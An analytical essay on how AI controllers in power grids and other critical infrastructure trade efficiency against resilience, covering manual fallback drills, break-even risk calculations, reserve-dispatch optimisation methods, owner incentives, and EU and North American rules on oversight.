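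When humans take over, the amount of work matters as much as the time. At NATS, automatic processing handled 700 to 800 flight plans in a typical busy hour, but staff could enter only about 60 by hand. A second control centre had terminals, but its staff had not been trained to enter complete plans. Edwards and Lee describe the same problem in plans for future air traffic control. Automation would allow more aircraft into each sector with smaller safety buffers, and if it failed, a controller could be unable to handle them all.

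Staffing for a full manual fallback can be expensive. NATS estimated that it would need about 200 more people, at £10.75 million a year, to handle 80% of the automatic system's work by hand, and that they would make more errors. The review panel agreed that this was not justified. NATS instead reduced demand to a level people could manage, allowing 360 flights an hour at first, then 60, then 30. Operators of other systems can plan a similar reduced mode, such as running a plant at a throughput they have shown they can control by hand.

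Handing control back to humans can make a failure worse. *Risks Out-of-Control When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) presents Rayo and colleagues' re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. In some of them, automation compensated for another system's fault until the aircraft was in an unusual state, and the crew then received control late and abruptly. Hidden connections also made backups fail together. Because the re-analysis covered only incidents and accidents, it does not show how often automation prevented them. For *Designing Graceful Degradation into Complex Systems*, Edwards and Lee (2018) interviewed 12 retired air traffic controllers, who also described technical, environmental and human problems that made one another worse.

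People can also improvise in ways no designer planned. In 2007 a truck hit a telephone pole and cut off communications at the Memphis control centre while about 200 aircraft were in its airspace. According to Edwards and Lee's earlier review, the controllers kept the service going with their own mobile phones. This improvisation required people who knew the traffic and had been controlling it minutes before.

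### Drills with the AI switched off

Regular drills are the obvious remedy for lost skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift, or using a simulator where that is impractical. CISA and its partners want operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control and to include ways of bypassing the AI in their emergency procedures, and drills show whether those procedures work.

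Some industries already require recent practice. In the United States, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Each year, operators also take an operating test and practise specified emergencies. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings every 90 days. A rule for AI-controlled plants would have to count only hours worked with the AI off, since an operator could otherwise meet it by watching a screen while the AI ran the plant.

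The direct cost of regular manual control can be small. If five crews each run the plant without AI for one 8-hour shift a quarter, the plant is without AI for 40 of about 2,190 hours, or 1.8% of the time. If the AI saves €1 million a year, the owner loses about €18,000 of that saving. An hour of manual control every day would cost about €42,000 a year.

The bigger drawback is that the drill itself is risky. Operators will want to hold it on a quiet night, when a mistake does little harm, but they will then learn little about how the backup would perform on a hot afternoon at full load. The backup for the example tank would have passed every test at night. Plants can combine live drills at moderate load with simulated ones at the current peak. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge recommended using it to teach general strategies for solving problems.

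Switching the AI off also carries risks. Stewart and colleagues rate the consequences of doing without AI as high for grid fault detection, where manual methods may be too slow in widespread emergencies. For such functions, it makes sense to drill with a conventional automatic backup rather than with people alone.

The evidence does not settle how often operators should drill. *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures*, a medical article, reports that some studies found skills intact after 14 months while others found a decline after six. Many of the studies were small. Pilots who rely on automation keep their manual control better than the thinking skills that manual flying requires, so practice in diagnosing faults may help operators more than practice in moving valves. Gan and Gan caution that none of the existing evidence isolates the effect of practice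 on later performance.

Retraining after the AI has failed comes too late for that failure. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, skill declines by 10% per period and new training takes four periods to help. To have one unit of skill left just before the training takes effect, an organisation has to start with

$$\frac{1}{0.9^3}\approx 1.37$$

units. By that measure, a utility that needs ten capable operators throughout a long outage should have the equivalent of 14 at the start. Until help arrives, operators can compensate by being quicker to treat a reading as a fault. In the same model, accepting false alarms 20% of the time instead of 5% raised detection after the checker's failure from 21.5% to 50.6%. In a plant, that would mean more unnecessary slowdowns while the AI is out of service.

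A drill that begins with someone switching off the AI also leaves out the hardest part, which is recognising that the AI has gone wrong. Instructors can test this on a simulator by letting the AI keep running with a faulty sensor and give plausible but harmful advice. They can then record how long the crew takes to notice and whether the plant is still recoverable at that point.

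## How much efficiency to give up, and who decides

Suppose that running a regional grid closer to its limits saves €10 million a year, and that a collapse would cost everyone affected a total of €2 billion. If the tighter setting raises the yearly chance of collapse by $\Delta p$, it pays off on average only when

$$\Delta p<\frac{10}{2{,}000}=0.005$$

An increase of half a percentage point in the annual chance of collapse therefore cancels the whole gain. If the grid used to collapse once every 500 years on average, the owner would break even at one collapse about every 143 years. An authority that gives extra weight to very large losses, as in the cautious forest designs, would accept only a smaller increase.

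### What a clean record can prove

Many owners would judge the new setting by whether anything goes wrong. If the yearly chance of collapse is $p$, a grid gets through $n$ years without one with probability $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a chance of 0.5% or more with 95% confidence, the owner needs a clean run so long that it would have had at most a 5% chance of happening at that level of risk:

$$0.995^n\le 0.05,\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.995}\approx 598$$

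That is about 600 years. Twenty years without a collapse would rule out only a yearly chance of collapse above 14%. If the true chance were 2%, nearly all of it due to the tighter setting, the setting would cost about €40 million a year on average, four times what it saves. There would still be a 67% chance of no collapse in those twenty years.

Even 600 years would establish only the total risk. If the new setting raised the annual risk from 0.5% to 1%, the owner would need roughly 3,700 years at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The grid and its controller would also have to stay the same. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a vendor's update can alter how an AI tool behaves without changing the configuration baseline in CIP-010, NERC's rule on managing changes. The utility may never notice the update, and would then combine safe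 years from before and after it as if the controller had not changed.

Sixty similar grids could collect 600 years of experience in a decade. That helps with failures whose causes affect each grid separately. But if all sixty use the same model and it omits a rare event, sixty clean records provide little more evidence about that event than one would.

In practice, the decision depends mostly on what engineers believe before the change. Suppose they see a 90% chance that the tighter setting is harmless and a 10% chance that it adds two percentage points of risk. On average, the setting adds 0.2 points, which costs €4 million a year, so the owner should go ahead. Twenty years without a failure would lower the 10% only to about 7%. Operating data can expose a very bad setting, but most of the evidence for a reasonable one has to come from other sources.

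### Near misses, simulations and stress tests

Near misses are more common than collapses, so they provide evidence sooner. Engineers can split the yearly risk into two factors,

$$p\approx r\,q$$

where $r$ is how often the grid enters a dangerous state each year, such as losing two major lines within an hour, and $q$ is the chance that this leads to a collapse. If the grid enters that state 20 times in five years, $r$ is probably between 2.4 and 6.2.

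Engineers can't estimate $q$ from records, but they can start a simulator in the dangerous state and run it forward thousands of times. About 3,000 runs without a collapse would show with 95% confidence that $q$ is below one in 1,000 in the model. At four dangerous states a year, $p$ would then be below 0.4%, which is under the break-even point. At 6.2 a year, $p$ could be as high as 0.62%, so the engineers would need to show that $q$ is lower, which takes more runs but no more years of records. They also have to repeat the runs at the tighter setting, because a thinner margin can make each dangerous state far more likely to end in a collapse even if $r$ doesn't change.

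More simulation runs can't correct an omission in the model or lower the risk that comes from it. Suppose the simulations put the yearly risk at 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that they omit something that raises it to 10%. The average risk is then about 0.6%, most of it from the possible omission.

A stress test measures how large a disturbance the grid can take, without relying on probabilities. If the grid collapses after losing 2,500 MW at the old setting and 1,800 MW at the new one, managers can see that they are giving up 700 MW of protection for €10 million a year. Engineers can also search for the smallest combination of faults that causes a collapse. The search covers only faults that the simulator can represent, though it may find combinations that nobody had thought to test.

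Tests on real equipment can catch some of the remaining problems. CISA and its partners recommend testing an AI system first on purpose-built infrastructure, then on more realistic systems that include real control hardware, and only then in production. NESO applies the same caution to live operation by reducing inertia in stages.

### Buying caution in a small dispatch problem

Once the owner has decided how much risk to accept, the controller needs a rule that reflects that decision. Four standard methods for setting such a rule give different answers even to a very simple dispatch problem, which is deciding which power sources run and which stand by.

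An operator has to book standby power for the next hour at €10 per megawatt. Four wind farms may each deliver 100 MW less than forecast. The operator's model gives each farm a 10% chance of falling short and treats the farms as independent. The total shortfall $D$ is then 200 MW in 4.86% of hours, 300 MW in 0.36% and 400 MW in 0.01%.

A chance constraint limits how often the standby power $R$ may be too small:

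$$\Pr[D>R]\le 0.01$$

The cheapest solution is 200 MW, which leaves a gap in 0.37% of hours.

Conditional value at risk averages the worst cases, so the size of the gap counts too. For the worst 1% of hours it equals

$$\mathrm{CVaR}(D)=\min_t\left\{t+\frac{1}{0.01}\,\mathbb E\left[\max(D-t,0)\right]\right\}$$

The minimum here is 238 MW, at $t=200$. An operator who reserves 238 MW covers the average of the worst hours, but not every one of them.

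Robust optimisation drops the probabilities and requires the plan to work for every case in a chosen set. Covering all four farms would take 400 MW. Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, were concerned that such full protection can be too conservative, and let the designer adjust it. In their method, an uncertainty budget $\Gamma$ sets how many of the uncertain quantities may take their worst values at once:

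$$R\ge\max_{|S|\le\Gamma}\ \sum_{i\in S}s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the largest shortfall at farm $i$, and $S$ is any group of at most $\Gamma$ farms. With $\Gamma=3$ the operator books 300 MW.

The budget reduces the required reserve most when there are many small sources of uncertainty. If $n$ deviations are independent and as likely to be high as low, a budget of $\Gamma$ keeps the chance of breaking a constraint to at most $e^{-\Gamma^2/2n}$. For 100 equal wind farms with such errors, a budget of 31 keeps the chance below 1%, so the operator needs less than a third of the worst-case reserve. This bound no longer holds if one weather system can affect all 100 farms, because their errors are then not independent.

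Distributionally robust optimisation keeps the probabilities but assumes that they may be wrong by a limited amount. The plan has to satisfy

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathrm{CVaR}_P(D)\le R$$

where $\mathcal P$ is the set of distributions that the designer considers possible. If up to half a percentage point of probability may really belong to the worst outcome, in which all four farms fall short, the operator has to book 338 MW.

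The last column of the table shows how the plans perform if the model is wrong in one way: a single calm spell makes all four farms fall short together in 1% of hours. Each farm's total chance of falling short is still 10%, so the records of any one farm would look the same as before.

| Method | Standby power | Largest modelled gap | Hours with a gap, by the model | Hours with a gap, with calm spells |
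|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint at 1% | 200 MW | 200 MW | 0.37% | 1.28% |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 1% | 238 MW | 162 MW | 0.37% | 1.28% |
| Uncertainty budget of 3 | 300 MW | 100 MW | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| Distributionally robust | 338 MW | 62 MW | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| Full protection | 400 MW | None | 0% | 0% |

The chance constraint and conditional value at risk both assume independence, so calm spells make gaps more than three times as common under either. The budget uses no probabilities, but an operator would choose $\Gamma=3$ only if they believed that all four farms almost never fall short together. The distributionally robust plan allows for half a percentage point of misplaced probability, and although calm spells add a full point to the chance of the worst outcome, the plan still keeps the gap small.

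None of the methods covers an outcome missing from the list. If a 600 MW power line trips, even full protection leaves a 200 MW gap that load shedding has to close. All the methods also assume that the standby power arrives, but some providers in Britain failed to deliver theirs in 2019.

The break-even calculation can help the operator choose among the plans. Raising the reserve from 200 to 300 MW costs about €8.8 million a year and prevents about 32 gaps. If a collapse costs €2 billion, the extra reserve is worth buying when more than about one gap in 7,200 would have led to a collapse. On a grid with reliable load shedding, the true share may well be lower, so spending on relays can reduce the amount of reserve worth holding.

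### Is there really a trade-off?

Some people in the industry expect AI to improve both efficiency and resilience. ERCOT says machine learning has already proved able to improve real-time decisions and reduce risks to grid reliability. Utilities and analysts told Utility Dive that it is helping them meet reliability threats as demand grows. According to ClearanceJobs, Madhu Gottumukkala, CISA's acting director when the agency's guidance came out, also saw great promise for both performance and resilience but wanted operators to match it with vigilance.

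The best evidence for this view comes from three cases described earlier: Belgium's learned reserve sizing, the agents trained against an opponent in the 2020 grid competition, and the faster reactor switching that might have helped Spain. In all three, the older methods cost more and were less safe, so there was no need to choose between a cheaper grid and a safer one.

Others expect owners to turn any improvement into thinner margins. Woods's law of stretched systems predicts this, and the OPA team warned that spare lines attract traffic until they are full. Lee (2026) says in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industry is pursuing efficiency and competitive advantage while attention to the safety and resilience of operations lags far behind. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, and so has a commercial interest in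 that conclusion. The strongest support is the "squeeze and shift" rule, which process engineers already follow. For AI on power grids, the evidence is mostly simulation and analogy. A utility could test the claim directly by logging its margins for several years before and after installing a learned controller.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, raise a different objection that would hold even if owners kept their margins unchanged. They argue that AI copes with uncertainty that statistics can represent but struggles with cascades and surprises outside its training. They do not think people are reliable in a crisis either, because stress and too much information impair their judgement. They propose combining AI and human judgement within limits that people set.

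The optimists and the sceptics can both be right, because the optimists are describing what a better controller makes possible and the sceptics are describing what owners will do with it. In the earlier back-off example, the owner could have moved the set point from 93 to only 94, instead of to 96.5. That would earn an extra €1,000 a day and leave the chance of a breach during a 5-unit surge at 25%, as it was before. The remaining €2,500 a day from the full move comes from giving up protection. In a worse surge of 8 units, the chance of a breach would rise from 63% to 91% even with the set point at 94.

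Keeping margin also has drawbacks, which can include harm to people. The three-line grid meets the N-1 rule up to 200 MW. If demand reaches 210 MW for an hour on a hot evening, the operator has to cut off 10 MW of customers to keep to the rule, and some of them may depend on air conditioning or medical equipment. If the operator supplies everyone instead, a fault on one line could black out the whole city, perhaps for 12 hours.

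Cutting off 10 MW for an hour loses 10 megawatt-hours. A blackout would lose 2,520, so the expected losses are equal when the chance of a fault in that hour is about 0.4%. In calm weather, when the chance is 0.02%, the cut loses more energy than it saves on average. In a storm, when the chance is 2%, it saves a net 40 megawatt-hours on average. A fixed margin is therefore too large on some days and too small on others, which is a good argument for letting a model adjust it. But the operator has to be able to tell when the risk is high. In the Balkans in 2024, the automatic checks did not show the danger after the first line had failed.

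Margin can add to emissions too. A gas-fired station that runs at 150 MW only to be available emits roughly 60 tonnes of carbon dioxide an hour, and wind farms may have to shut down to make room for it. RAND, a US research institute, says the value of AI will depend on how much of its benefit remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and wider disruption. By that standard, a grid company should count both fuel savings and blackouts.

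In the OPA and forest simulations, the first bit of caution gave up little efficiency for the safety it added, but this may not hold at a refinery that earns money on every extra tonne. Building more power lines can also ease the choice by letting an operator have both a higher flow and a larger margin, at least until demand catches up. Robb (2026), writing as NERC's chief executive in *Change 4 mindsets to build a more resilient US grid*, says that some of the obstacles to new power infrastructure are self-imposed and come from a deeply rooted mindset.

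### Who keeps the savings and who pays for the collapse

The break-even point of half a percentage point counts everyone's losses. An operator that would pay only 5% of the €2 billion, through repairs, lost sales and fines, has a very different one:

$$\frac{10}{0.05\times 2{,}000}=0.1$$

The company profits on average from the tighter setting as long as the yearly chance of collapse rises by less than ten percentage points, but society as a whole loses once the rise exceeds 0.5 points. Customers bear most of the losses that the company doesn't, through spoiled goods, stopped work and medical emergencies, and few of them have any say in the setting.

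OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* puts the private sector's share of US critical infrastructure owners and operators at 80%. Public ownership would not remove the incentive to favor efficiency, because a public manager also sees the savings every year and will probably have left before a rare collapse. If the yearly risk of collapse is 2%, a manager who stays five years has about a 90% chance of never seeing one.

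Regulation can reverse the incentive. Where a regulator passes savings on to customers at the next price review, customers share the gain as well as the risk. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued in 1962 that a regulated company with a guaranteed return on its capital will tend to over-invest. The same company could own too many lines and still run them too hard if it earns a return on the lines and a bonus for cutting operating costs.

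Making the operator liable for the full €2 billion would leave its shareholders' break-even point at 3.3 percentage points. The company is worth €300 million, so it couldn't pay the full amount, and its shareholders would lose at most €300 million. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could judge the risk. They would face the same 600-year problem as the operator, but they could require stress tests as a condition of cover.

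A regulator could instead charge for the use of margin or set a minimum. If each unit of margin given up added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of collapse, the right charge would be €2 million a year per unit, minus the share of that expected loss the company would bear anyway. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that when a regulator is unsure of companies' costs, a limit on quantity tends to work better than a price if the damage rises steeply. A tightly coupled network close to the point of collapse fits that description, which favours a fixed minimum. Where coupling is loose and larger breaches cost only slightly more, a charge gives companies more freedom to find savings.

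Penalties also have to apply to the companies whose equipment provides the margin. Spain's rules set no penalty for power stations that supplied too little voltage control.

### Rules in Europe

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law on the subject. As Sharma and Pursiainen explain, it classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one whose failure or malfunction could endanger people or property and seriously disrupt the service.

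Such systems have to pass a conformity assessment and meet requirements for documentation and robustness. Providers must monitor them after sale and report incidents. The law permits fully automatic operation, but people must be able to oversee the system. Where relevant, it must have built-in limits that it can't override, and its overseers need training and the authority to step in.

The EU has delayed its rules for high-risk AI, giving companies longer to prepare. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, after large technology firms objected, and To Vima's *EU Delays High-Risk AI Rules to 2027 After Tech Pushback* listed utilities among the areas affected. The delay has since become law. According to the law firm VdA, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products, including their safety components, from 2 August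 2028. In the meantime, the N-1 and load-shedding rules still apply to European grid companies, whatever software they use.

The definition of a safety component may also leave out optimisers. An optimiser that moves a plant from 90% to 97% of its limit has not malfunctioned, and its owner could argue that the interlock is the safety component. FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself* adds that the law exempts narrow procedural tasks and some uses that a person reviews. If regulators read the definition narrowly, the strictest duties would apply to the interlock but not to the optimiser, even though the optimiser affects how often the interlock trips.

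Sharma and Pursiainen's own scheme is more useful here, because it separates four kinds of oversight by task.

| Role of people | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|
| None in routine operation | Balancing within milliseconds, stopping electrical cascades |
| Supervise and override | Steady operation, predictive maintenance |
| Approve each action | Restoring or reconfiguring service |
| Set goals, limits and thresholds | Crises and strategic choices |

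A single grid can use all four at once. Choosing the size of the margin belongs in the last row, even when the controller working within that margin runs unsupervised. A company that lets its optimiser choose the margin has delegated a strategic decision along with the routine work.

### Rules and proposals in North America

Unlike the AI Act, the guidance from CISA and its partners explicitly calls for AI systems that can fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations. It also advises owners to check, before buying AI, whether an established technology would do the job, and to keep control over when a vendor's AI features are on or off. But it has no penalties. It warns that most international technical standards for AI suit office computing better than industrial control, so an owner who wants to follow the guidance has few detailed tests to cite in a contract.

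The guidance includes a fictional example of AI that predicts generator failures, with targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% gain in equipment effectiveness. These targets are sensible for a maintenance tool, but an owner who used them for a controller would also need to measure safety margin. Otherwise, the controller could meet every target by running the plant closer to its limits.

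Grid-reliability rules in North America have focused on AI as a customer. In May 2026 NERC issued an alert requiring companies to take seven actions on large computing sites. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that oversee compliance, explained in its *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) that NERC acted because such sites had cut their demand or caused large oscillations within seconds, leaving little or no room to respond in real time. In a July order, the federal energy regulator, FERC (2026), recounted NERC's argument that the situation called for quick and decisive action. Walton noted in October that the standards that followed needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. NERC filed its proposal in November.

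These rules make the grid's disturbances smaller, which helps any controller, but they do not settle how close to its limits an AI may run the grid. A NERC white paper, summarised by the American Public Power Association, examines AI in real-time operations but is not binding. For now, a US utility that installs a learned controller must meet the same operating limits as before and can decide for itself how to use any margin above them.

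Recent proposals would give resilience more weight. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. The industry group wants operational resilience to become a central aim of US policy on AI security. Its main concern is attackers who use AI against industrial controllers. Better defences and recovery plans would also help after an accidental failure, but they would not stop an owner from running with less margin to increase output.

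In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper of 3 December 2026, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue that AI is spreading through infrastructure faster than the means of managing its risks, and that infrastructure and AI depend on each other, since AI needs power, water and telecommunications. They also expect AI to displace staff gradually, which would leave fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. Their recommendations to federal and state governments, companies and other organisations apply established practice for introducing risky technology.

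Pendleton and colleagues argue for adding resilience measures now. They think investment in AI is strong enough to cover the cost, and that adding the measures later could be prohibitively expensive. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and say utilities have struggled with the resulting threats ever since. The three-line grid also illustrates the problem with delay. A learned model finds an extra 20 MW of capacity. If a regulator reserves it before anyone has used it, the owner loses only a possible gain. Once the owner has sold that capacity and the city has grown to depend on it, restoring the margin means building another line or cutting customers off.
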